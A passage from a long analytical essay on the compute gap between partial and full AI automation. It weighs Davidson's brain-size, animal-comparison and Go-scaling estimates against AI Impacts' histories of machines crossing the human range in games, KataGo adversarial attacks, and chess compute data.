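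Davidson's second step assumes that a brain with 10% more volume performs 10% more operations per second. His evidence is that across primate species, the numbers of neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) are roughly proportional to brain volume. But among humans, neurons seem to be less densely packed in larger brains. In a 1997 study of 94 people by Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 85% more volume went with only 61% more neurons.

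If computation depends on the number of neurons, the gap is smaller, because a person would need about 13% more brain volume to have 10% more neurons. A 10% increase in computation would then go with 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5. Davidson gives this calculation in a footnote and leaves it out of his estimate to be conservative. He warns that he may have made a mistake, but the arithmetic is correct if volume affects IQ only through the number of neurons.

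This correction would largely offset the lower correlations in recent studies. At a correlation of 0.25, it raises the gain from 3.8 to 4.9 IQ points per 10%, for a gap of 1.9 OOMs. At 0.19, it raises the gain from 2.9 to 3.7 points, for a gap of 2.5 OOMs. Davidson's 4.5 points is between the two corrected gains, so it may be about right even though the correlation needed to reproduce it is probably too high. But the correction relies on a single small study, and nobody knows whether neuron count is the right measure of a brain's computation.

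### From 10% to a factor of ten

If the SD of brain volume is 10%, about 95% of people have brains within 20% of the average size. The largest brain in that range is 1.5 times the size of the smallest, a difference of about four steps of 10%, whereas Davidson's derivation needs 24 steps. On his figures, an IQ of 45 corresponds to a brain less than a third of the average size, and an IQ of 155 to one more than three times the average. People with these scores exist, but their brains are not nearly that small or large, because most differences in IQ have other causes.

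The result of such a long extrapolation depends on the shape of the curve. Davidson assumes that each 10% increase in brain size adds the same number of IQ points, whatever the starting size. If the curve were instead a straight line, each extra tenth of an average brain would add 4.5 points, and a brain ten times the average size would add about 405 points rather than 109. A straight line cannot be right over the whole range, since it would give a person with an IQ of 45 a brain of negative size. But the two curves are so close across most people's brain sizes that human data could hardly be used to tell them apart.

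Nave and colleagues also report that the association seems weaker, or even absent, among people with the smallest and largest brains. Their sample had few such people, so this is weak evidence about the shape of the curve. But if gains do level off above the normal range, a tenfold larger brain would add far fewer than 110 points, and the gap would be wider.

The fourth step also adds IQ points together as if they were equal units. IQ only ranks people, so going from 45 to 60 may not take the same improvement in a brain as going from 140 to 155. Only about one person in 8,000 scores below 45, and about as many score above 155, so there are very few people to calibrate the ends of the scale against. Davidson's narrower range depends on the same assumption, because it halves the gap by halving the number of points.

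Even a scale with equal units would not show what share of paid work a system could do at each score, so Davidson is guessing when he claims that the range from 45 to 155 spans the gap. Among other follow-up work, he suggests measuring how IQ relates to output on important tasks such as research, then combining the result with the relationship between IQ and brain size. This would help replace the guess with evidence.

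### Chimpanzees and rats

Comparisons between species involve much larger differences in brain size. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and slightly more than three times as many synapses. Davidson supposes that evolution also improved the brain's design, or software, by a factor of about three. Together these make a human brain equivalent to a chimpanzee brain with about ten times as much computing power.

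He converts that factor to training compute in the same two ways as before. If compute grows with the square of model size, a factor of ten becomes a factor of 100, or two OOMs. If compute follows lifetime learning, the factor stays at ten, or one OOM, because the two species learn for about the same length of time. The chimpanzee comparison gives a gap of one to two OOMs, assuming that going from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap.

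Comparing humans with rats gives a much larger gap. Rat brains have about 100 times fewer synapses than ours, and Davidson allows another factor of ten for software, making a total of three OOMs. Squaring this combined factor gives six OOMs of training compute. The lifetime method gives 4.5 OOMs, three for the brain and 1.5 for our longer childhood. Davidson's range from the rat comparison is about four to six OOMs.

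| Comparison | Difference in effective brain computation | Gap from the square rule | Gap from lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee to human | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| Rat to human | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 4.5 OOMs |

The relevant comparison depends on how small a brain could do 20% of people's cognitive work. Chimpanzees and rats cannot do anything close to that today, but evolution did not select them for such work, whereas developers train AI for the tasks they want it to do. Davidson therefore asks what an animal could do if evolution had optimised its brain for useful work. He thinks it is "not crazy" that rats could then perform 20% of cognitive tasks, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible. If even a chimpanzee optimised in this way could not reach 20%, the gap would be smaller than the distance between chimpanzees and people.

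Nobody can run that experiment, but its result would change the estimate by several OOMs. Davidson proposes studying animals whose brains are 3, 10, 30 and 100 times smaller than ours, and asking what work each could do if it had the right motivation or if evolution had selected for that work. His best guess from the animal evidence is a gap of about three OOMs, though he considers one OOM plausible.

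The chimpanzee comparison is also a rough check on the extrapolation from human brains. By Davidson's figures, a human brain reduced to a third of its size, with no change in design, would have an IQ of about 48, or 67 if the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.19. A person with an IQ of 67 can hold a conversation and do many paid jobs, and a chimpanzee can do neither. Either evolution substantially improved the brain's design as well as enlarging it, or differences in size matter more between species than the correlation within humans suggests. The first possibility fits Davidson's allowance for software, while the second would make the human-based estimate of the gap too large.

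### Does a larger model behave like a larger brain?

The third step applies the result for brains to AI models, and the direction of any error is unclear. Davidson notes that models could benefit more from extra size than brains do. One reason is that a larger model can perform more calculations in sequence. Another is that developers can adjust its algorithms to suit the new scale, whereas people with larger brains get no comparable redesign.

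His main version also counts the compute needed for extra training data but not any improvement from it. The data on brains compare people who have had similar amounts of experience, so the 110 points are the benefit of extra size alone. The square rule, however, assumes ten times as much training data as well as ten times the size. If the extra data helps, a model trained with 100 times as much compute should gain more than 110 points, and two OOMs is an overestimate.

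The lifetime version avoids this mismatch, but it assumes that, with the amount of data fixed, AI training benefits as much from extra size as human learning does. People may have better learning algorithms than AI systems, in which case a larger model might need the additional data just to match the gains of a larger brain. Davidson recognises that lifetime learning could scale better or worse than AI training and does not settle which version is right.

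Grace's comparison with chess shows that the analogy between brain size and compute could be far off. Using a very rough estimate of how intelligence affects chess, she calculated that doubling a person's brain size would add about 300 Elo points, whereas doubling a chess program's hardware added only 30 to 60. If AI in general gained as little from extra compute as those programs did, the brain data would understate the gap, in OOMs, by a factor of five to ten. Grace used the same numbers to suggest that AI built on the principles of human intelligence might scale much better than chess programs and cross the human range faster.

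### AI's uneven strengths

Davidson considers all of these estimates too low, mainly because they leave out AI's comparative advantage at some tasks. Calculators, for example, easily multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. An AI with large advantages like this could perform 20% of cognitive tasks while remaining far below human level at the rest. It would reach that 20% with less compute than its general ability suggests, so the compute gap between there and full automation would be larger.

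Among people, brain size is more strongly related to some abilities than to others. In UK Biobank, its correlation was 0.19 with reasoning, 0.11 with memory for numbers and 0.05 with accuracy in a visual memory task, and there was no clear association with reaction time. The memory and reaction tests were less reliable, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, a brain ten times larger might improve some skills far more than others, and a single IQ figure would not show this.

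Davidson weighs the variants together and estimates from the human brain calculation that the gap is about one OOM. He raises his best guess to two or three OOMs to allow for AI's uneven strengths, but still considers 0.5 OOMs plausible. The published summary combines the human and animal evidence into a single figure of about two OOMs.

The one to two OOMs added for uneven strengths are a judgement, and they affect the result more than the choice of correlation does. Replacing 0.30 with 0.19 multiplies every version of the human calculation by about 1.6. Davidson's one OOM becomes 1.6, and adding the same allowance gives a total of 2.6 to 3.6. The better-supported correlation of 0.25 gives 2.2 to 3.2, close to his original range. Brain studies could make the human calculation more precise, but they contain almost no information about the allowance, which depends on how the difficulty of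 tasks varies for machines.

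## How long machines took to go from beginner to champion

Machines have already crossed the human range, from beginner to champion, in several games and a few other tasks, so forecasters can look up how long it took. This avoids drawing conclusions about machines from brains, but each case covers only one narrow skill.

In October 2020, AI Impacts published short histories of five such tasks. For each task, it tried to find the year when a program first performed like a human beginner and the year when one first matched or beat the best people. The table gives the results, along with those from an earlier AI Impacts history of screening for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) and the dates for poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question.

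| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years | Weakest part of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: Rybka 1.2, rated 2902 | 49 | The 1957 rating has no known source |
| Go | Before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 | Early programs had no ratings |
| English draughts | About 1956: Samuel's program beats novices | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the champion | About 38 | The champion withdrew through illness |
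| StarCraft | 1998: programs can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | About 20 | The start rests on private conversations |
| Limit poker | 1997: Loki plays better than average | 2015: Cepheus is unbeatable | 18 | Programs seldom played ordinary people |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012: AlexNet beats a typical volunteer | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 | Very few people took the test |
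| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: an algorithm just below specialists | 2016: Google's system matches specialists | 20 | The range starts near the top |

Machines took between 18 and 49 years on the games and three years on the photographs, but the rows don't all cover the same range of ability. The starting level is a novice in some rows and an already skilled person in others, and the endpoint varies from a win over one professional to perfect play.

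### Where the range starts

The start date for chess is hard to check. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from a graph by Moravec, who gives no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a program rated above 1000 in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing to 56 years. AI Impacts used the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the range. The first complete chess program also dates from 1957, so machines seem to have played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play.

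Choosing a different starting level would change the result much more than using a different source. Chess programs gained about 2,100 points in 49 years, an average of 43 a year. AI Impacts cites 800 as a typical beginner's rating, 1500 as an average player's and 2200 as professional level. At a steady 43 points a year, a program would need about 16 years to go from beginner to average, 16 more to reach professional level, and another 16 to reach Rybka's rating. Measuring from the average player would therefore give about 33 years for chess, and measuring from professional level would give about 16.

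It is unclear exactly when Go programs reached the level of a human beginner. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that the first program dates from 1968, but she doesn't know how well it played. Early programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. She cites informed guesses by David Fotland, a Go programmer, and by a Go wiki, which suggest that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. If they did so soon after 1968, they took nearly 50 years to go from beginner to champion.

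The records for draughts are also thin. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes that it found discrepancies there. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts infers, partly from a rise in IBM's share price, that the program played at beginner level. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind Chinook, provides better evidence in a book, where he writes that Samuel's program easily beat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he did not win that title until 1966.

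For photographs, the low end of the range comes from five people. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and its standard test allows a program or person five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts staff and a few friends took this test for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, the winning program of 2012, was the first to beat that median, but it did not beat the best of the five. A range that started from that person would therefore be even shorter than three years.

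The history of automated retinopathy screening starts close to expert level. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares algorithms with eye specialists, who on average detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The 1996 algorithm detected 88% and cleared 84%, so it already beat specialists on the first measure but not the second. Google's 2016 system detected 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson says that going from just below expert level to slightly above it took about ten years, but the two dates are 20 years apart. Either way, algorithms took at least about a decade to cross a small part of the human range, which suggests that the width of a range is a poor guide to how long machines take to cross it.

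### Where the range ends

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If that match counts as reaching champion level, machines took 40 years to get there from beginner level instead of 49. But a single match is weak evidence of who is stronger. A player rated 100 points below an opponent has an expected score of 0.36 per game. If two games in five end in a draw, the weaker player will win a six-game match like Kasparov's about one time in nine.

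AI Impacts instead used the date when a program's rating passed the highest human rating. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 had 2902 points on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, while the highest rating any person had reached was Kasparov's 2851. These ratings come from different lists, and Elo ratings only predict results between players on a common scale. But this has little effect on the date, since a 100-point mismatch between the lists would move it by a little over two years at the average pace of improvement.

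In draughts, Chinook became champion after Marion Tinsley withdrew from their match because of pancreatic cancer. All six games they had played were draws. Tinsley was far better than any other player, so machines probably reached the level of the second-best person earlier. In 2007, Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and worked out how to play that way from the opening position. Machines therefore took about 51 years to go from beginner to perfect play.

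Limit poker's 18 years are also measured to perfect play, so they look long beside the other games. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes Polaris, a program begun in 2007 that narrowly lost to two professionals and then beat a team of six. Programs took only about a decade to get from better-than-average play to that victory.

The timeline for StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, ends at a level well below the best human. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, labels 2018 as superhuman in his table, but he claims only a high professional level in the text. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, won 5–0 against a professional known as MaNa, who finished around 13th in that year's international circuit. How good AlphaStar was also depends on whether a program may give commands faster than human hands can. Korzekwa also starts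 his timeline with the original StarCraft of 1998, but AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010.

The high end of the human range on ImageNet is one person who practised on a few hundred pictures and then mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 others. The program that AI Impacts counts as superhuman had an error rate of 4.5%. With only 1,500 pictures, chance could easily move the person's score by half a percentage point, so the program's lead may not be real. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and sets the superhuman threshold at half that error rate, which programs reached in 2017. Nobody has made a career of labelling these pictures, as Kasparov did of chess, and the human range tends to be narrow on tasks people haven't practised.

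### Effort and money

Calendar years don't show how many people worked on a problem. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in his spare time in 1951, and Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program as part of a thesis. Large companies later took over some of this work. IBM built Deep Blue, and DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaStar. From 2010, many teams worked on the same pictures at once in ImageNet's annual contest, and ImageNet has the shortest crossing in the table.

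None of these histories adjusts for effort. Machines might have taken a long time to go from beginner to champion because the range of human ability is wide, or because few people were working on the problem for most of that time. If companies invest heavily once a program is close to beating the champion, progress will look faster near the top than it would have with steady funding. General AI already attracts enormous investment, so the years when a few enthusiasts wrote game programs are a poor guide to how long it will take to go from partial to full automation.

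### Fast and slow stretches

Go programs improved slowly at first, then quickly. In 1997, the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. Such handicaps offset differences in skill at roughly one stone per rank, so the program may have been as many as 11 ranks weaker than the child. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. In May 2017, it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

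AlphaGo crossed the professional range in about six months, after programs had taken decades to reach it. This may be partly because the range was short, since Grace notes that the top Go ranks seem to be closer together than the lower ones. AlphaGo's method is also part of the explanation. A reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), in which Scott Alexander weighed Grace's evidence, pointed out that older chess programs examined enormous numbers of move sequences, while AlphaGo had learned to ignore obviously bad ones.

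Image recognition also had a sudden jump. The winning error rate on ImageNet fell from 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, then to 16.4% with AlexNet in 2012. At the previous rate, that last drop would have taken between four and five years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that the jump equalled less than ten years of earlier progress, though two years of results are a weak basis for a trend.

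Chess programs improved more steadily, and their pace did not change much when they passed the best human. From 2006 to July 2020, the best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year, compared with 43 a year within the human range. This fits Bostrom's image of AI as a train that does not stop at Humanville Station, although chess programs took half a century to cross the human range.

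### Weaknesses after the superhuman date

A program can beat every champion and still have weaknesses that a beginner doesn't have. Long after Deep Blue's victory, people could still play some chess positions better than computers, and a person and a computer working together could beat either alone. The most thorough evidence of such weaknesses comes from Go.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go programs normally improve by playing against themselves, but these played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They were therefore rewarded for finding KataGo's mistakes, whether or not they played good Go. They could query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's internal settings.

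The first attacking program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and training it took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this tactic and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, a capture KataGo failed to predict. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

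Amateurs can easily beat the attacking programs. Strong human players have learned the ring attack and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other programs with the same weakness, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

These results undermine an assumption behind the date for Go. AlphaGo's three games against Ke Jie were too few to establish that it was stronger, so Grace added a second comparison. A version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the version from May. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, she reasons, the October version should have won more than half. This assumes that strength is a single scale on which advantages add up, as in Elo ratings. On such a scale, an attacker that beats KataGo could not lose to amateurs whom KataGo would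 easily beat. The assumption is probably good enough for two versions of AlphaGo playing ordinary Go, but it fails when an opponent looks for weaknesses.

Defences have not solved the problem. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

- KataGo's developer had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training since December 2022. The updated program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, with KataGo examining 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against the version of December 2023 at a lower but still superhuman setting.
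- Tseng and colleagues put a program through nine rounds of training, each against a newly trained attacker. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but a fresh one won 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the program's computation. More search helped the defender without making it safe.
- They also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the usual type was to blame. The ring attack worked on that one too.

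The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the KataGo result as an example of how vulnerable such programs are. It also describes a faster way to search for weaknesses, which does not require training an attacker.

Medical and visual tasks have a similar problem, but it usually comes from unfamiliar data rather than a hostile opponent. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) notes that people still outperform object-recognition models in real applications, even though the models do well on standard tests.

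A program can therefore beat the champion well before it could replace people. An employer needs a system that can handle unusual cases and customers who try to cheat it. AlphaGo beat the top Go player in 2017, but seven years later Tseng and colleagues could still make the strongest public Go program lose to opponents that amateurs would beat. So the durations in the table probably understate how long it takes to match people in every respect, at least for jobs where rare failures are serious.

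### Two lessons from the same record

Grace and Alexander at first drew opposite lessons from the history of Go. In an introduction to AI risk that he wrote before reading her evidence, Alexander emphasised that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children to beating the world's best, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming a champion. He took this as support for Yudkowsky's claim that AI would pass through the human range quickly. Grace, writing 14 months before AlphaGo beat Lee, saw decades of gradual improvement in chess and Go, and about two decades in backgammon.

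Both descriptions are accurate because they cover different parts of the range. AlphaGo's rapid improvement hardly affects Grace's total, since programs had already been improving for almost 30 years. The decades that programs spent at the level of weak amateurs are irrelevant to a forecaster who wants to know how quickly a program that can just beat one professional will beat them all.

Few people earn a living from Go or chess without being very good at it, so the range of ability among people worth employing, which matters most for automation, lies near the top. AlphaGo crossed that range in months, while chess programs took about 16 years if they progressed steadily. The times differ by a factor of about 30, even though progress from beginner to champion looks slow in both games.

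Grace also argued that general AI might not follow the pattern of games, because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more training data may drive progress in general AI. AI Impacts adds that the time AI took to cross the human range in the past will be a less useful guide if AI begins to improve itself. These points make a slow passage less certain but do not show that it will be fast. A new method let AlphaGo cross the professional range quickly, but nobody knows how often general AI will benefit from comparable inventions.

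### Why the years do not carry over

Even if forecasters knew accurately how long machines took to go from beginner to champion at chess, they could not infer from it how many years general AI will take. AI developers' resources now grow much faster, so developers cross the same gap in fewer years.

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware for chess programs doubled every two years from 1957 to 2006 and that nothing else contributed to their progress. Effective compute would then have grown by 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, or 7.4 OOMs over the 49 years. In Davidson's simulation for Coefficient Giving, effective compute grows by four OOMs in a median of three years, or 1.3 OOMs a year. At that rate, the same 7.4 OOMs would take five and a half years. At the 0.48 OOMs a year in his simpler example, they would take about 15 years.

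The adjustment can also go the other way. A company that takes up a neglected game can increase the computation used on it a hundredfold (two OOMs) in a year. If some of AlphaGo's speed came from such a sudden increase, its six months would be too optimistic a guide for general AI, whose developers already do the largest training runs in the world and cannot easily make them a hundred times larger.

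## How much compute it takes to cross the human range in chess and Go

Training compute goes into building a game program, mostly by having it play practice games and learn from them. Play compute goes into choosing each move during a match. Davidson's effective FLOP gap counts only training compute. Modern Go programs learn to play, so their training compute is direct evidence about the gap. For most of their history, chess programs got stronger by looking further ahead during play, so their record needs converting before it can be compared with the gap.

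### Davidson's Go estimate

Davidson's method in the *Takeoff speeds report* is to divide the width of the human range by the improvement that each doubling of training compute brings:

doublings = width of the range in Elo points ÷ Elo points gained per doubling

Davidson puts the best Go player in the world at 3,800 points and an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points lower. He estimated the gain per doubling of training compute from graphs in the 2017 paper by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind on AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Each doubling, which is about 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs), had added about 300 to 700 points.

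Gaining 2,800 points takes four doublings of compute at 700 points per doubling, and just over nine at 300. That is 1.2 to 2.8 orders of magnitude, which Davidson rounds to between one and three.

Intermediate amateurs aren't paid to play Go, so he also tries starting just below professional level, which begins at around 2,700 points. From an advanced amateur at 2,400, the remaining 1,400 points take two to five doublings of compute, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. Overall, he estimates from the Go evidence that the gap is about one OOM. He trusts this more than his similar comparison between language models because it is better grounded in human ability.

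### What one training curve can hide

The graphs follow a program as its training continues. The effective FLOP gap compares two systems, each trained with as little compute as possible for its level, and those would normally be networks of different sizes. A large network needs more compute before it plays well, but it ends up stronger than a small one, which learns quickly and then stops improving.

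Suppose a small network reaches amateur level with one unit of compute, while a large one needs 10 units to reach amateur level and 100 to beat the champion. The gap is then two orders of magnitude, because the least compute that reaches amateur level is one unit. Measuring the gap from the large network's curve alone would give only one order of magnitude.

The error can also go the other way. A network that is too small for the amount of training it receives reaches champion level late, so its training curve exaggerates the gap. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that AlphaGo Zero barely improved during a long final stretch of its training. Extrapolating from much simpler games, they suggest that its network may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train it, though they are unsure that the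 extrapolation holds for Go.

The gain per doubling varies along a curve like this. DeepMind (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero at over 5,000 points after 40 days of training, about 4,000 above an intermediate amateur. If it had gained 300 points per doubling throughout, it would have reached amateur level within about six minutes of starting. At 700 points per doubling, it would have taken about 18 hours, which is much more plausible. So the program probably gained far more than 300 points per doubling early on and far less near the end, and the result of Davidson's calculation depends on which part of the curve he used.

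Search also complicates the estimate. AlphaGo Zero explores many continuations before each move, which raises its rating. If the amateur-level and champion-level programs search the same amount, this need not affect the ratio of their training compute. But if the champion-level program searches more, some of the improvement credited to training comes from compute used during play.

Ratings from games between related programs can also be inflated. A new version may learn to exploit the old one's habits and win almost every game against it, without becoming much harder for a person to beat. Davidson divides a range measured on people by a gain measured on programs, so if a program's points were worth half as much against people, the gap would double. The two scales seem to agree near champion level, where DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3,700, close to Davidson's 3,800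 for the best human player. But this is only one comparison, and it doesn't test the scale at amateur level.

### Measuring the slope across many programs

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided the problem of the single curve by training about 200 networks of different sizes, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The networks played Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Larger boards make the game harder, and Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He trained the networks with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind method that also learns by self-play.

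Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, 1,024 games per pair. For each amount of compute, Jones took the strongest snapshot from any network. The ratings of these snapshots rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until the programs played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope was the same for every board size, which is some reason to apply that slope to a bigger game.

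A slope of 500 points per OOM is 150 per doubling, at most half of Davidson's figure. At that slope, a program with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 70%. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three and compares it to a lottery, an idea credited to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two times in three. Perhaps training gives a program a stock of strategies, and the program with more of them is more likely to have the best one, but Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

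Jones also checked whether the rating system had distorted the result by rating each snapshot only on its games against one top program. The data were noisier and the slope rose to 600.

Neumann and Gros did a similar experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They describe the result with an exponent α:

playing strength ∝ (training compute)^α

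Elo points gained per OOM = 400 × α

The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 points per OOM. They calculate that Jones's data would give about 1.3, or 520 points. They trained each kind of program six times and compared the Connect Four programs with a solver that plays the game perfectly, so neither a lucky run nor inflated ratings is likely to explain the low figure. They don't know the cause. It may be that Jones made networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width, or that the games differ. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning could change the exponents.

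Using these slopes in Davidson's sum changes the answer by a factor of up to ten.

| Source of the slope | Elo points per OOM | Intermediate amateur to champion (2,800 points) | Advanced amateur to champion (1,400 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's high figure | 2,300 | 1.2 OOMs | 0.6 OOMs |
| AlphaGo Zero, Davidson's low figure | 1,000 | 2.8 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
| Jones, Hex, rated against one top program | 600 | 4.7 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |
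| Jones, Hex, main result | 500 | 5.6 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 12.7 OOMs | 6.4 OOMs |

### KataGo as a check

The slopes from small games look too flat for Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo reached superhuman strength in 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly 513 GPU-days. If reaching intermediate amateur level took 12.7 OOMs less compute, KataGo would have got there in under ten microseconds on one GPU. With Jones's main slope, it would have taken under two minutes. KataGo averaged about one practice game every ten seconds per GPU, so it would have played about ten games in that time. Even if its small early network played 50 times as fast, it would have had to learn amateur Go from about 500 games.

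Wu also reports that people who ran the KataGo code on a single GPU reached the level of a strong or top human amateur within days. If that took five days, the full KataGo run used about 100 times as much compute, or two OOMs more. KataGo had passed the best human players by the end of that run, so the compute gap between a strong amateur and a champion should be somewhat smaller.

This fits the upper part of Davidson's range of 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs and casts doubt on the lower part. At his high figure of 700 points per doubling, reaching advanced amateur level should have taken over 100 GPU-days, but hobbyists did it in far fewer. The check is approximate because "days" is vague and the hobbyists may have used different GPUs and improved versions of the code.

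KataGo's training also avoids part of the problem with AlphaGo Zero's curve. Wu began with a small network and switched to larger ones three times during the run, so the early stages used closer to the minimum compute needed to reach a low level of play.

Better algorithms can change the size of the gap as well as the compute each system needs. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, with about a fiftieth of the computation (1.4 GPU-years instead of 74). That saving of 1.7 OOMs is larger than Davidson's whole estimate for Go. The ratio between amateur and champion programs would stay the same if the saving applied equally to both, but some of Wu's changes helped one more than the other. For example, letting the network take the whole board into account when judging a local position greatly improved the later stages of training. An improvement like that reduces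 the compute needed to reach champion level more than the compute needed to reach amateur level, which narrows the gap.

By the time Wang and colleagues found their attacks on KataGo, its latest networks had been trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much as the version that first overtook ELF OpenGo. Two orders of magnitude more training compute than strong amateur play requires may therefore not be enough for reliable play.

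### Chess and compute during play

Traditional chess programs search through possible sequences of moves and evaluate the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten possible moves, searching four moves ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and searching six ahead would mean evaluating a million. Each additional move multiplies the work by ten, so programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in strength.

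In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Programs with ten times as much computing power were rated 242 points higher on average. The Deep Blue team expected a similar gain when planning the machine that would face Kasparov, about 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

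The table applies both figures to the levels that AI Impacts used for its history of chess, with Rybka's 2902 as the endpoint.

| Start of the range | Elo points to cross | OOMs of play compute at 242 points each | OOMs at 200 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner, 800 | 2,100 | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| Average player, 1500 | 1,400 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Professional level, 2200 | 700 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The computing power that programs used grew by less than the first row requires, so better software must have made up the difference. Thompson and colleagues found an increase of about eight OOMs over the 62 years, which implies six to seven by 2006.

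### Hardware's share of the progress

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, leaving 12% for other factors such as better algorithms. But 88% is too high as an estimate of hardware's share of the progress. Hardware and software improved together for six decades, so a comparison that includes only computing power counts some of the gains from better software as gains from hardware.

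Their own figures give a lower share. Eight OOMs at 242 points each come to about 1,940 points. If novice level was 800, the rise to 3547 was about 2,750 points, and hardware would account for about 70% of it. This is probably still too high, because the 242 points include some of the benefit of better software. Grace's figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware is equivalent to 100 to 200 points per OOM, which would reduce hardware's share to between 29% and 58%.

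Tests that change only the hardware or only the software are better evidence. Thompson and colleagues cite one study in which a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on a single desktop computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised chips and examined 200 million positions per second. They also cite evidence that old programs become much stronger on modern hardware. Hardware and software both made a large difference, and the desktop result is hard to reconcile with a software share as small as 12%. But some of software's contribution may depend on better hardware, because programmers can use fast computers to test and tune a program that later runs on a slow one.

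The 1994 desktop also limits the play-compute gap. Because effective compute assumes 2020 algorithms, the gap depends on how much less computing power a modern program could use and still play like a beginner. The desktop's processor ran at 100 million cycles per second, which gave it about 18 billion cycles in a three-minute move. If judging one position takes at least a thousand cycles, the program could examine at most 18 million positions per move. It must examine at least one, so the distance from there down to a beginner is at most about seven OOMs, and the table's 8.7 to 10.5 OOMs cannot be right for modern software. Even a program that examines very few positions probably plays better than a beginner if it judges them well.

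### From play compute to training compute

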